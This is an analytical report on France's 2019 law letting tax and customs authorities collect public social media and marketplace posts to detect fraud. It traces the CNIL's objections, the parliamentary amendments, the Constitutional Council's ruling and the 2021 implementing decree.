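# The CNIL's 2019 opinion on using social media data to detect tax fraud in France

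## What did the French government want to do with social media data in 2019?

In the autumn of 2019 the French government asked Parliament to let the tax and customs administrations automatically collect public posts from social networks and online marketplaces in bulk and search them for signs of fraud. The measure was an article of the finance bill for 2020 and was to run for three years as an experiment. On 12 September 2019, before the bill reached Parliament, France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), gave a largely critical opinion on the draft. Parliament narrowed the article that autumn and passed it in December.

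The tax administration is the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), which collects most French taxes and audits the people and companies who owe them. Customs, formally the Direction générale des douanes et droits indirects, controls goods at the border and handles indirect taxes on products such as alcohol and tobacco. In 2019 both worked under Gérald Darmanin, the minister for public action and accounts, who was in effect the budget minister.

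The CNIL is an independent authority that supervises how companies and the state use personal data under a law of 6 January 1978, which also obliges the government to consult it on bills dealing with such data. The government sent it the draft on 28 August 2019 as an urgent request, which left the CNIL about two weeks to prepare its answer, the *Délibération n° 2019-114 du 12 septembre 2019* (2019). CNIL opinions are not binding, as the centrist deputy Philippe Latombe reminded Darmanin that October in *Usage de données personnelles par l'administration fiscale*, a question he put to the minister in the National Assembly. But the CNIL had to publish this opinion, so deputies could read its objections while they were still considering the bill.

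The clause was article 9 in the draft that the CNIL read, article 57 in the bill that the Assembly debated, and article 154 in the resulting law, no. 2019-1479 of 28 December 2019. Later official texts, such as the CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-124 du 10 décembre 2020* (2021), also use the number 154. This report uses "article 154" for all three versions.

The dispute over the plan involved a few legal ideas. Information about an identifiable person remains protected personal data even after that person has posted it publicly. Proportionality means that an intrusion into private life must be necessary for a legitimate aim and no greater than that aim warrants. Data minimisation is the narrower rule that a body should collect only the data its purpose requires. In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data, while a directive of 27 April 2016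 covers authorities that use data to prevent, detect or prosecute crime. The government placed article 154 under the directive, according to Latombe's (2019) report for the Assembly's law committee, *Avis sur le projet de loi de finances pour 2020*. By December, when it defended the finished law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before promulgation, the government was also relying on the GDPR (Gouvernement, 2019).

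### What the administrations could already search

Both administrations already had experience with data mining, the use of statistics and algorithms to find patterns in large files. The DGFiP had been developing a system called *ciblage de la fraude et valorisation des requêtes* (CFVR) since 2013 to pick out tax files worth checking. A ministerial order formally created it in February 2014 as a six-month trial.

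The CNIL's *Délibération n° 2014-045 du 30 janvier 2014* (2014) outlines how that first version worked. It drew on eleven existing files, which held the identities and business roles of individuals and the identities and finances of companies. One file recorded whether a taxpayer had a bank account abroad. Analysts looked for characteristics that cases of proven fraud had in common and built a statistical model of them. Tax specialists reviewed the results, and the analysts then repeated the process with better data or better criteria. The output was a business's registration number, name and address, together with the risk criteria it met.

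The CNIL found this legitimate because the result would be one signal among others. No audit would follow from it automatically, and tax officials would first confirm or dismiss the risk. The CNIL also wrote that CFVR was not a profiling tool for identifying potential fraudsters directly. The trial became permanent for businesses in 2017, and the DGFiP extended it to individuals the same year. But in its current public notice about the system, the *Document de présentation du traitement de ciblage de la fraude*, the DGFiP states that CFVR profiles taxpayers to predict possible breaches. An official must still examine each file before any audit begins.

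Customs had a similar but smaller program. Since 2016, its risk analysis and targeting service had been analyzing in bulk the customs declarations filed electronically, looking for anomalies that might indicate a false declaration.

Latombe reported that the state had recovered €5.6 billion in the first nine months of 2019, about €640 million of it through data mining alone, compared with €4 billion in the same months of 2018. He concluded that the administrations might not need anything beyond these methods. Guillaume Vuilletet, who spoke for the governing majority in the same committee debate, argued that the existing tools had reached their limits and that the government was asking for new ones for that reason.

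In its press release of 1 October 2019, *PLF 2020*, the Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics explained that computerised searches were limited to three kinds of data: what people had declared to the tax or customs administration, what came from other administrations (including foreign ones, through automatic exchange of information), and paid databases. These searches did not cover social networks or marketplaces. Officials could already open a public page and note what they saw, as the government later pointed out to the Constitutional Council, but they had to do it by hand, page by page.

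A model trained on tax declarations is good at finding declarations that look wrong. It is much less useful when someone runs a business without ever declaring it, which French tax law calls a hidden activity (*activité occulte*), because there is no declaration to check. The government told the CNIL that it wanted to find these people, who were unknown to the tax administration and had no proceedings open against them.

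### The draft clause

Article 154 as the CNIL first saw it would have allowed each administration, for three years, to collect and exploit "freely accessible" content that users had published on online platforms. The drafters used the consumer code's very broad definition of "platform", which covers any professional service, paid or free, that puts people in touch online to sell goods, provide services, or exchange or share content. Latombe listed YouTube, Dailymotion, Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn, discussion forums, Airbnb and eBay as platforms. Search engines and directories fell outside the definition because the code deals with them separately. He took "freely accessible" to mean visible without typing a password or opening an account.

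The drafters also didn't specify a technique, writing only of "computerised" processing. The CNIL observed that the word could cover anything from an official using a computer to a self-learning algorithm, which works out its own rules from the data. Such an algorithm would first need a learning phase, in which the administration would gather a large volume of data and work out which indicators are associated with fraud. In the operating phase, the administration would use those indicators to look for possible cases and pass them to its investigators.

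The administrations could use the power only to look for offences on a list, and the list was long. On the tax side it covered:

- failure to file a return, either after a formal notice from the tax administration or because the business was a hidden activity;
- inaccuracies and omissions in a return;
- breaches of the rules on indirect taxes, whatever their gravity;
- illegal production, sale or transport of tobacco and alcohol, and trade in precious metals with false hallmarks.

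The customs offences covered included smuggling, undeclared imports and exports, false statements about the value or origin of goods, and moving the proceeds of customs or drug offences across the border. But two of the customs code articles cited in the draft cover lesser offences, including leaving goods off a ship's manifest and living in a free zone where the law forbids it. Ministers had spoken of the most serious frauds, but their draft covered much more, and the CNIL raised this discrepancy.

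The first draft allowed the administrations to keep the data for up to one year after collection. It also required an evaluation of the experiment, with the results sent to Parliament at least six months before the experiment ended. In principle, this would give deputies time to judge the experiment before anyone proposed extending it.

The government changed several of these terms between the CNIL's opinion and the tabling of the bill. A law firm's newsletter, Chapelle Avocat's *La collecte et l'exploitation des données des utilisateurs de réseaux sociaux* (2019), reproduces the revised text. Data that could help to establish one of the listed offences could be kept for a year, or until the end of any proceedings that used them. All other data had to be deleted within thirty days. The new text ruled out facial recognition, allowed only specially authorised officials to do the work, and required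 the evaluation to be sent to the CNIL as well. People would have the right to see the data held on them but not to object to the collection. The government would set the practical rules by decree after consulting the Conseil d'État.

### The government's case

The best argument for article 154 is that people who sell goods or services online without declaring it have to be visible to customers, even though a search of declarations would miss them. In the assessment that accompanied the bill, which Latombe quotes, the government argued that social networks can be used to advertise undeclared work and that marketplaces let people sell without making themselves known to the administration. It also expected to find contraband, counterfeits and online tobacco sales this way. If the evidence is public and officials may already read it one page at a time, it seems odd to forbid them the only method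 that could handle the volume.

When Darmanin answered Latombe in the Assembly, he put another fraud first, that of people who live in France but claim to spend more than six months of the year abroad, and so to owe little or no tax in France. "Today", he told deputies, the administration had no means of checking such claims. Public posts might show where a person really spends the year. The size of the problem is hard to judge. The explanatory note to an amendment, on the website of the Assemblée nationale, gives an average of 160 to 170 field audits a year for individuals' false residence abroad. That figure could mean that the planned data collection was wide for such a small target, but it could also reflect the lack of means to check claims that Darmanin described.

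The government did not fully explain why it wanted data from social networks as well as online marketplaces until December, in its observations to the Constitutional Council. It argued that the offences occurred on both kinds of platform, and that illegal trade would move to social networks if the law left them out. It also wanted to catch people who commit fraud entirely offline but mention it on a public page. The argument that trade would move seems fairly strong for sellers and smugglers, since a trader can switch platforms in minutes. It does little to justify searching social networks for false residence, which involves no trading.

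Opponents doubted that Facebook would reveal the largest frauds. Ugo Bernalicis, a left-wing deputy who had co-written an Assembly report on financial crime, told the law committee that none of the tax, police or prosecution services he had interviewed for the report had asked for access to social media data. He thought the biggest tax evaders do not post their photographs there. This argument is stronger for wealthy evaders than for undeclared sellers. Vuilletet, for the majority, thought that the government was aiming at €15 to 20 billion of fraud rather than the €80 billion often quoted, but he gave no basis for the figure. Neither the press release nor Darmanin's reply contained an estimate of how much the new searches would bring in.

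The Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics also presented the experiment as modelled on practice in the United Kingdom and the United States, and Darmanin said that Britain and the democracies of southern Europe respect individual liberties and do the same. Neither named a programme or a result, so these examples show at most that France would not be the only country doing this.

The ministry relied more on the safeguards. It pointed to the deletion deadlines and to the "very restricted" number of officials who would have access, whom Latombe identified as the existing CFVR team and its customs counterpart. The ministry promised that the CNIL would examine the decree and that Parliament would receive a report before the experiment ended. It had also assured the CNIL that no audit would follow automatically from the algorithm's results, the same condition the CNIL had set for CFVR in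 2014.

Finally, the government took credit for seeking Parliament's approval. Darmanin said that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises ministers on bills, had raised no objection to the measure and thought a government regulation would be enough. The CNIL wanted a law because civil liberties were at stake, and he had sided with the CNIL. He also told deputies that the CNIL had "authorised" the scheme on condition that the legislature approved it. This overstated the CNIL's support, since its September opinion left the decision to Parliament and expressed reservations about nearly every part of the draft. Latombe agreed that a law was necessary but was unhappy that the measure was in a finance bill, which gives deputies little time to assess how such a clause affects people's rights.

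## What did the CNIL object to, and which of its requests did Parliament accept?

The CNIL had complained about haste before Latombe did. In its opinion of 12 September, it said it strongly regretted having to rule under an urgent referral on a plan for mass data collection with substantial effects on private life. The ministry had answered questions about some of the offences, but it had not sent the CNIL material to justify the full list, the three-year duration or the one-year retention period.

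Even so, the CNIL did not reject the scheme. It left Parliament to decide whether such a system was desirable and, if so, what rules should govern it. It accepted that fighting tax fraud is an objective of constitutional value and, given the technical work involved, did not consider a three-year duration disproportionate in principle.

### The main argument

The CNIL's central objection was that article 154 would have the administrations first gather data on everyone who had posted accessible content on the platforms, and then search it for reasons to doubt someone. In a targeted investigation, an official starts with a doubt about someone and gathers data to settle it. The CNIL called the new approach "a form of reversal" of the administrations' working methods and a significant change of scale.

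The contrast is perhaps a little too sharp, because CFVR was already running statistical models over the files of people whom nobody suspected. The kind of data was new in 2019, though. Tax files hold information that people or institutions supplied for official purposes, whereas a social network also holds family photographs and political arguments. The CNIL noted that the collection would go well beyond what was relevant to tax or customs.

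The government replied that the content was public anyway. The CNIL held that the administrations still had to collect data fairly and lawfully, even if users knew that someone might copy their pages in bulk. People who create a public profile can correct or delete it at any time, but they can't do this to a copy held elsewhere. This is a good answer to the argument that officials could already read the same pages by hand, because officials working by hand can save pages for only a small number of people.

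The CNIL also feared that users might censor themselves if the state collected everything they posted publicly. It offered no evidence of how large this effect would be. The prediction is plausible for a network where people discuss politics or religion, but much less so for a site where they sell used goods.

The CNIL expected a particularly serious intrusion into private life because of the number of people and the volume of data involved. Such an intrusion would be acceptable only if it was strictly necessary, proportionate to its aim and subject to sufficient safeguards. The CNIL concluded that proportionality was not assured "at this stage", which left the government and Parliament room to amend the draft.

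The CNIL also doubted that the system would be efficient or technically feasible, without explaining why. These doubts matter for proportionality because an intrusion is harder to justify if it catches few fraudsters. Latombe (2019), in *Avis fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, found no figures in the government's impact study that would resolve them. He had asked the DGFiP whether it had compared the plan with foreign systems such as Connect, the British tax authority's data-mining tool, but received no answer.

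### Doubts about the details

The CNIL doubted that some of the listed offences required such a tool. When a taxpayer has ignored a formal notice to file a return, the tax administration has already established the breach, whereas the government was looking for people it did not know about. The CNIL also questioned including every breach of the indirect tax rules. The ministry replied that leaving these out would exclude some deliberate frauds that no other article covered. The CNIL did not dispute this, but it still thought the ministry had not shown why all of them should be included. It had similar doubts about the two customs articles on lesser offences, though it noted the ministry's point that they carry high penalties.

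The CNIL also questioned whether an experiment needed to cover every kind of platform from the start, but it did not propose leaving out social networks in particular.

Because the algorithms were self-learning, the administrations would discover the signs of fraud only during the learning phase and could not describe the system's main features in advance, so Parliament would be authorising a system that had not yet been designed. The CNIL therefore asked that it and Parliament receive an interim report at the end of the learning phase.

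The draft did not specify who had to have posted the data, so the administrations could have collected a friend's comment about someone's weekend building work as well as that person's own advertisement. The CNIL wanted them to collect only what registered users had published about themselves. For sensitive data, which the law in principle forbids collecting, it wanted safeguards limiting what the administrations recorded to the strict minimum. If no technical filter could exclude irrelevant data during collection, it wanted them to delete that data immediately afterwards.

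Photographs raised the possibility of facial recognition. The ministry had said it would not use the technology, but the CNIL wanted this written into the law. The CNIL did not object in principle to keeping data for one year, but it asked for a significantly shorter period unless the government could show that it needed the full year.

### What Parliament changed

The bill that the government tabled already banned facial recognition, set the thirty-day limit and required that the CNIL be sent a copy of the evaluation. Parliament made the other changes that autumn. The table compares the CNIL's requests and doubts with the text that Parliament passed in December.

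| What the CNIL wanted or questioned | What Parliament enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic audits | A competent service must corroborate the results; the administrations can use the data against someone only in a formal control procedure | Accepted |
| An express ban on facial recognition | A ban | Accepted |
| Immediate deletion of irrelevant data | Five working days for sensitive or clearly unrelated data; thirty days for other data that do not help to establish an offence | Partly accepted |
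| Much less than a year's retention, unless justified | Up to one year for data strictly necessary to establish an offence, or until the end of any proceedings that use them | Period unchanged, stricter test |
| Consultation on the implementing decree | The government must seek the CNIL's opinion | Accepted |
| A data protection impact assessment | The administrations must carry one out and send it to the CNIL | Accepted |
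| An interim report after the learning phase | A first evaluation at least eighteen months before the end of the experiment | Accepted, with different timing |
| A final evaluation sent to the CNIL as well as Parliament | A final report to both at least six months before the end | Accepted |
| Fewer offences | A much shorter list, still including failure to file after a formal notice | Mostly accepted |
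| Fewer platforms | The consumer code's full definition | Refused |
| Only data that users publish about themselves | Content "manifestly made public" by users, with no express exclusion of posts about other people | Refused as an express rule |

Several of the accepted requests added little to the government's existing obligations. The 1978 law already required it to consult the CNIL on the decree, and European law already required an impact assessment for high-risk processing. The 1978 law also generally prohibits officials from basing a significant decision about someone solely on automated profiling. The deputies' amendments did make these duties explicit. In *Amendement n° II-2130*, Gaillot, De Temmerman and colleagues (2019) cited the CNIL's opinion as their reason for writing the consultation into article 154.

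#### The law committee's vote on social networks

Latombe had planned to recommend deleting the clause. On the morning of 30 October, when the law committee met, he withdrew his deletion amendment because the government seemed willing to negotiate. He proposed a series of safeguards instead.

The most important of these would have excluded social networks, video platforms and discussion forums from the scheme. In *Amendement n° II-CL77* (2019), Latombe argued that such sites may host illicit trade but mainly serve free expression, so mass collection there would be disproportionate. Vuilletet opposed it because the boundaries between types of platform are porous, but the committee adopted it. He admitted a few minutes later that this had not been entirely planned.

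The committee also voted to bar subcontractors from processing or storing the data, to make the decree specify how the system would remain proportionate, and to require an annual evaluation. It rejected Latombe's amendments on third-party posts and on the immediate deletion of irrelevant data. Vuilletet and his colleague Laetitia Avia preferred a fixed maximum period for deletion, because officials can interpret "without delay" loosely. Latombe replied that the DGFiP did not yet know how it would proceed and had chosen thirty days for convenience.

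The law committee's votes were only advisory and the full Assembly worked from the government's original text, so the exclusion of social networks needed a second vote, which never took place. On 13 November the Assembly adopted the wording of *Amendement n° II-2169* (Untermaier, Pires Beaune and colleagues, 2019), a Socialist group amendment identical to the finance committee's. It limited collection to content that users had "manifestly made public", but kept the full definition of platforms. Three competing amendments then fell automatically. One of them, no. 2335, was probably Latombe's restriction on platforms, judging by its place among the amendments he had carried over from the law committee. *Amendement n° II-1562* (Thill) would also have excluded social networks, but nobody defended it in the chamber.

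#### The case for deleting the clause

The Assembly first considered ten amendments to remove the clause, which came from across the opposition and from a few deputies closer to the government. On the right, Gosselin, Le Fur and colleagues (2019) argued in *Amendement n° II-157* that the bill had not answered all the CNIL's reservations and that users would have to limit what they said. The Communist deputies objected to generalised surveillance. Éric Coquerel, of the left-wing La France insoumise, wanted the state to hire tax inspectors instead of cutting their numbers while buying software. Michel Castellani, a Corsican deputy, asked what a future government might do with the tool.

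In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 13 novembre 2019* (2019), Darmanin compared the system to security cameras, saying that the authorities film everyone, keep the pictures for a few days and use them only when an offence comes to light. Raphaël Schellenberger, from the right, answered that investigators normally consult camera footage after someone has reported a crime, whereas this system would itself trigger the investigation. Darmanin replied that algorithms already search video footage for suspicious behaviour and that a person still decides what to do about it. This addressed automatic decisions, but not the CNIL's objection to collecting data on everyone first.

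Latombe, who had returned to asking for deletion, objected that the proposed compromise shortened the list of offences without narrowing the data collection. He told Darmanin, in substance, that the government wanted to catch only one kind of fish but its net would bring in an enormous quantity of data. He suggested collecting from fewer platforms, or searching by keyword as buyers do.

The Assembly rejected the ten amendments by 66 votes to 21. Éric Woerth, who chaired the finance committee and belonged to the same party as Gosselin, supported keeping the clause with stronger guarantees. Darmanin had already promised to accept the finance committee's amendments, which probably made the clause easier to defend.

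#### Fewer offences, but not less collection

That evening the Assembly cut the list of offences. *Amendement n° II-2168* (Untermaier, Pires Beaune and colleagues, 2019) removed the general article on indirect taxes and the two customs articles that the CNIL had questioned. It kept inaccurate tax returns only in cases involving the rules on tax residence. According to its explanatory note, this excluded 97% of breaches concerning taxes that require a return. The finance committee tabled an identical amendment.

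The figure measures the reduction in what the administrations could look for, not in the data they would collect, which was Latombe's point. The amendment still covered failure to file after a formal notice, which the CNIL had questioned and the Conseil constitutionnel (the Constitutional Council) later struck out. On the customs side, according to the Council's commentary, the remaining offences were smuggling, undeclared imports and exports, and laundering the proceeds of customs or drug offences.

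The Assembly went further than prohibiting automatic audits. *Amendement n° II-2564* (Giraud, Cariou and colleagues, 2019) proposed requiring the team running the algorithm to pass any signs of an offence to the competent tax or customs service, which would have to check them against other information. The administration could use the data against someone only after opening a formal control procedure, with the usual rights of defence.

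#### Third-party posts and the retention limits

The deputies did not accept the CNIL's request about third-party posts. *Amendement n° II-2338* (Latombe, 2019) would have allowed the administrations to use only what people had manifestly made public about themselves. Joël Giraud, who presented the finance committee's position, opposed it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mercredi 13 novembre 2019* (2019). He said that fraudsters often get someone else to advertise for them and that the administration cannot always identify who posted something. He also thought the amendments the Assembly had just adopted narrowed the clause considerably and gave sufficient guarantees.

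The point about advertising is sound for undeclared trade but hardly applies to false residence. The difficulty of identifying authors is a problem for the government, because if the tax administration cannot tell who wrote a post, it will struggle to show that the person concerned made it public. Latombe and Emmanuelle Ménard, an independent deputy, also warned that malicious comments could bring an innocent person to the administration's attention. Darmanin relied on human checks to catch such cases, and the Assembly rejected the amendment.

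The Assembly adopted a three-tier compromise on data retention. Sensitive data and data clearly unrelated to the listed offences could be kept for up to five working days. Other data that did not help to establish an offence could be kept for up to thirty days. Darmanin had told deputies that afternoon that the administration would delete data after five days instead of thirty, but this was true only of the first tier.

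Latombe objected that the state should not hold data on people's religion or sexual orientation even for five days. Darmanin maintained that the algorithms would return only data matching the search criteria. That claim is hard to reconcile with a rule for deleting unrelated data, which implies that the system will collect some.

The Assembly kept the one-year limit for the third tier, useful data, and rejected proposals for four and six months. But it tightened the test by requiring that data be "strictly necessary" for establishing an offence as well as likely to help. Darmanin justified the year by saying that the algorithm might produce many leads at once, and that auditors would need weeks or months to check them and schedule audits. The CNIL had asked for this kind of explanation in September, although Darmanin did not estimate the number of leads.

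The Senate tried to tighten the first two limits by voting for immediate destruction of sensitive data and reducing the thirty-day limit to fifteen. When the bill returned to the Assembly in December, *Amendement n° 929* (Giraud, 2019) restored the five-day limit for sensitive data, and *Amendement n° 930* (Giraud, 2019) restored the thirty-day limit. Deputies also rejected two last attempts to delete the clause. In *Amendement n° 377*, Dumas, Castellani and colleagues (2019) approved of the aim but not the means. In *Amendement n° 601*, Rubin, Autain and colleagues (2019) objected to the vagueness about how the algorithm would use the data.

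### What the CNIL wanted in the evaluations

The CNIL had asked for an interim report at the end of the learning phase, when there would be a working design to examine. Parliament instead chose a fixed date. *Amendement n° II-2568* (Giraud, Cariou and colleagues, 2019) set the first evaluation for halfway through the three years, replacing the annual evaluation that the law committee had wanted. A fixed date is easier to enforce, but if the learning phase ran late, the first evaluation would contain little.

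The CNIL was also specific about what these reports should contain. As a minimum, it asked for:

- a description of how the administrations ran the system, technically and operationally;
- the precise categories of data, indicators and information they used;
- a complete list of the websites and other online sources from which they collected data;
- details of any algorithms, including their settings and how they worked;
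- measured results, including estimated revenue and costs;
- the method used to judge the quality of the system;
- figures on how many people exercised their data protection rights;
- the security measures protecting the data;
- general conclusions on how the system worked and on any ethical, legal or technical difficulties.

The list of nine items would have let readers compare the money recovered with the cost and extent of the data collection, which nobody could do in 2019. But the amendment on evaluations set only their dates and recipients, and did not require the government to cover any of the items.

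## What limits did the courts set, and what counts as public content?

In December 2019, two groups of deputies and one of senators asked the Constitutional Council to review the finance law before promulgation. On 27 December, the Council upheld most of article 154 (decision 2019-796 DC, paragraphs 78 to 96). It struck out one offence and defined two phrases, "freely accessible" and "manifestly made public", which the CNIL and the ministry were arguing about a year later.

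### The case against article 154

The deputies and senators argued that the article had no place in a finance law. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2019-796 DC du 27 décembre 2019*, some of them also argued that it created a system of internet surveillance that breached the right to private life and, because users might censor themselves, freedom of expression.

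La Quadrature du Net, an association that defends civil liberties online, sent the Council a more detailed argument on 23 December. Le Querrec (2019) made three points on its behalf in *Contribution extérieure sur l'article 57 du projet de loi de finances*.

One objection was procedural. A finance law may contain only certain kinds of provision, and the Constitutional Council strikes out anything else as a budget rider. The association argued that article 154 fitted none of the permitted categories, and cited a press report that the Conseil d'État had reached the same view when it advised the government. The government replied that rules on checking taxes are part of the rules on collecting them, which a finance law may include, and that earlier finance laws had created similar tools, such as a national file of life insurance contracts in 2013. The Council agreed with the government, but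 it struck out thirteen other provisions of the same law as riders on its own initiative.

The association's main complaint was mass surveillance. The bill's explanatory statement described collecting data "en masse", and article 154 set no limit on the volume. Le Querrec argued that the administrations might process data on almost the whole population to look for about 3% of tax breaches, the share left after Parliament had shortened the list of offences. That comparison is a little unfair, because a small share of breaches can account for a large share of the money. The association had a stronger argument when it questioned why automation was necessary at all, since the government had produced no figures showing that manual searches were inadequate.

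It also worried about confidential information that someone else had published, and about content that people posted by mistake and deleted after the administration had copied it. Like Latombe, it objected to holding sensitive data even for five working days.

In its observations to the Council, the government answered most of these objections. It said that capping the number of people checked would make no sense because it would amount to a quota of offences. It also said that officials needed the five days because sorting out sensitive data was complex and could not be fully automated, especially while the algorithms were still learning. It argued that people who deliberately publish their data can expect less protection for it, and pointed out that the GDPR lifts its ban on processing sensitive data once the person concerned has manifestly made it public. On self-censorship, it said that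 officials could already read public pages, so any deterrent effect existed before article 154, and that anyone who wanted to keep something from the tax administration could share it with a smaller circle. But a person who does that has stopped speaking in public because of the tax administration, which is the self-censorship the challengers complained about.

La Quadrature du Net's last argument was that the human check would be meaningless. In 2018 the Council had ruled that an administration may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without supervision. Article 154 formally complied, because an official would decide whether to open an audit. But the association argued that, since the state wanted self-learning algorithms to find patterns that people cannot detect, the official who received an alert would be unable to judge whether it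 was right. The government pointed to the rule that another service must corroborate the results.

How much an official can check depends on what the algorithm produces. The official has little to check in a risk score that nobody can explain, but can read a hundred advertisements for used cars posted by someone with no registered business.

### Why the Council accepted most of it

The Council agreed with the challengers that article 154 intruded on private life. It found that the article allowed the administrations to collect large volumes of data about many people indiscriminately, then combine the data and look for correlations. This was an interference "even if" the people concerned had made the data public, much as the CNIL had maintained in September. It could also discourage people from using the platforms.

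The Council then weighed the intrusion against the aim of fighting tax fraud and tax evasion, which is an objective of constitutional value. When two constitutional requirements conflict, Parliament has to reconcile them, and the Council asks whether the result is unbalanced. This seems to leave Parliament more room than the test the Council applied in 2014, when it struck down a national register of consumer loans. The register's purpose, preventing excessive debt, was only a matter of general interest, so the Council asked whether the intrusion was proportionate to it. The law creating the register had also not limited how many employees of banks and lenders could consult it. Article 154 avoided this defect, because only specially authorised officials of at least the rank of controller could run the system, and they were bound by professional secrecy.

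The other safeguards counted together, and the Council's commentary goes through them in turn:

- **Offences.** The internet makes most of the listed offences possible or easier, which justified looking for them there. False foreign residence has no such link, but Parliament had regarded it as one of the most serious ways of escaping tax and a particularly hard one to detect.
- **Sensitive data.** The administrations could do nothing with these except identify and destroy them.
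- **Human assessment.** The Council took the corroboration rule to mean that an official must assess each person's situation individually before any proceedings begin.
- **Individual rights.** Besides seeing their data, people could have it corrected or erased and could restrict its use.

The Council also required the government, under the supervision of the courts, to ensure that the algorithms collected, used and kept only strictly necessary data. This left the hardest part of the proportionality question to a future decree.

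Given these safeguards, the Council held that the balance between privacy and the fight against fraud was "not unbalanced". The test for restrictions on freedom of expression is stricter, because they must be necessary, suited to their aim and proportionate. The Council held that article 154 passed this test for the same reasons. This is probably the weakest part of the decision, because the safeguards limit the harm but do not show that automated collection was necessary. The Council did not separately answer the argument that officials could keep searching by hand.

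### The offence the Council struck out

The version that Parliament passed still allowed the administrations to look for people who had failed to file a tax return within thirty days of a formal notice, a breach that carries a 40% surcharge. The Council removed this power because the administration already knows about such breaches, as the CNIL had pointed out in September. This breach also lacked the features that had justified keeping the others, since it does not depend on the internet and is neither especially serious nor hard to detect.

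The government did little to defend the inclusion of this offence. In its observations on proportionality, it left the offence out when listing the serious offences that article 154 targeted. The ruling probably had little practical effect, because the administrations could still collect data from the same platforms to look for the other offences on the list.

Paragraph 96, on what should happen after three years, mattered more for the future. Before making the system permanent, Parliament would have to take the evaluation into account, in particular how effective the system had been against fraud, given the intrusion on people's rights and whether the administrations had respected the safeguards. The Council could then review the system's constitutionality again, despite having approved it in 2019. The Council did not specify what the evaluation had to contain or how much fraud the system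 would need to find.

### Two phrases with a lot of work to do

Article 154 allowed the administrations to collect only content that was both "freely accessible" and "manifestly made public" by users. In paragraph 87, the Council confirmed Latombe's reading that "freely accessible" excludes anything behind a password or registration, and held that content is "manifestly made public" only if it relates to the person who deliberately disclosed it.

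The second definition gave the article a limit that deputies had refused to write into it about six weeks earlier. On 13 November they rejected Latombe's amendment, which would have limited the administrations to what people had published about themselves. By 23 December the government was telling the Council that the phrase already excluded data about third parties who had not made it public. The Council adopted much the same reading.

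The CNIL examined the ministry's draft implementing decree in its *Délibération no 2020-124 du 10 décembre 2020* and found that the ministry interpreted both phrases more broadly than the Council had.

#### Accounts and registration

The ministry planned to collect data either through an application programming interface (API), which a platform uses to supply data directly to other people's software, or through web scraping, in which a program visits pages and copies their content. The CNIL observed that the ministry would need a developer account to use an API and a user account to scrape pages.

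When the CNIL asked how this fitted with the ban on content behind registration, the ministry answered that "freely accessible" depended on the poster's privacy settings. In its view, a post was freely accessible if the poster had made it public or had chosen no setting, whatever technical means the administration used to collect it. The CNIL considered content freely accessible only if people could see it without an account or password.

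The ministry's interpretation would allow the collection of posts that any member of a members-only network can read, but the CNIL's would not. The ministry had a reasonable point that the author of such a post has little expectation of privacy. But the Council had expressly mentioned registration, and that word would seem to exclude nothing if the ministry were right. The plan for scraping was also awkward to reconcile with the ministry's own draft, which prohibited false identities and accounts created specially for collection.

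As a compromise, the CNIL was willing to let the administrations open developer accounts to use APIs, provided they used them only for content that a visitor without an account could see. It wanted this written into the decree.

#### Default settings and other people's comments

The draft also allowed the administrations, under certain conditions, to collect comments that third parties had written on someone's page. The ministry argued that comments on marketplaces are public by nature because the business depends on them. On social networks, it said, users can change their privacy settings, delete a comment or report it to the platform. The ministry considered that a user who does none of these things has deliberately disclosed the content.

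The CNIL disagreed, arguing that deliberate disclosure requires a voluntary act by the account holder and that leaving a privacy setting unchanged does not count. It asked the ministry not to collect third-party comments. It also insisted that the government not issue the decree until the ministry had found a technical way to collect only what people had deliberately disclosed about themselves.

The ministry's position was hard to reconcile with what the government had told the Council a year earlier, that the phrase covered data people had themselves taken the initiative to make accessible. Someone who never opens the settings menu hasn't taken that initiative. The argument about marketplaces is stronger, since a seller chooses a site knowing that buyers will leave reviews there, but it is still the buyer who writes the review.

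The CNIL's rule on default settings would be difficult to apply. Software can detect that a post is public, but usually not whether its author chose that setting or never noticed it. Applying the rule strictly might exclude a lot of content that people intended everyone to see.

### What the decree allowed

The government issued decree no. 2021-148 on 11 February 2021, two months after the CNIL's opinion. *Tax administrations and the use of information from social networks*, an article from the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), describes the decree's main rules on collection. The table compares them with the CNIL's requests.

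| What the CNIL asked for | What the decree provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No collection of content that requires registration or a password | A ban on assumed identities and accounts used specially for collection, except accounts for platforms' APIs | Largely accepted |
| API accounts used only for content visible without an account | The exception for API accounts; CIAT mentions no such limit on it | Unclear |
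| No collection of third-party comments | A ban on exploiting comments and other interactions on a user's personal page | Accepted, at least for use |
| No treating an unchanged default setting as deliberate disclosure | CIAT mentions no specific rule | Apparently left open |
| A separate legal text for the operating phase | One decree for both the learning phase and the operating phase | Refused |

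The CNIL got most of what it wanted on comments, but the wording differs from its request, because a ban on exploiting comments does not necessarily stop a program from copying them with the rest of a page. It is also less clear how the ban applies to marketplace reviews, since a seller's page may not be a "personal page". The DGFiP's current public notice, the *Document de présentation du traitement de données à caractère personnel*, describes a stricter practice. It excludes all processing of information supplied by a third party, such as a photograph in which someone else has tagged the person. It also rules out collection from platforms for sensitive data, such as dating or health applications. The limit on registration, however, has since been loosened. The same notice, which reflects an amendment of December 2023, allows the DGFiP to collect from platforms that require it to have an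 account.

The CNIL noted that a single decree could describe the later collection only in general terms, because the fraud indicators would be identified only through the learning phase.

The decree allowed two broad types of data in the operating phase. Some identify the account holder, such as a profile identifier, a pseudonym, contact details and links to the same person's other pages. The rest had to point towards one of the offences, and so depended on what the administrations were looking for:

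- For hidden activity, they could look for keywords and behaviour typical of a trade. An example is a private user who posts more than a set number of advertisements of one kind in a single day.
- For false foreign residence, they could collect signs of where a person had been, but only for people already on a list of suspected cases.
- For customs offences, they could collect photographs of products, shipping information and measures of a page's age, activity and audience.

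In December 2019, the government told the Council that the DGFiP planned to use photographs only where they contained text, such as a scanned document. Photographs later took on a larger role than this suggested. CIAT lists images, photographs and videos among the material the tax administration could use to work out a location.

### The challenge to the decree

La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree. The court dismissed the case on 22 July 2022. VATupdate's *High court rules tax authorities may use open social media data* (2022) lists the decision as no. 451653.

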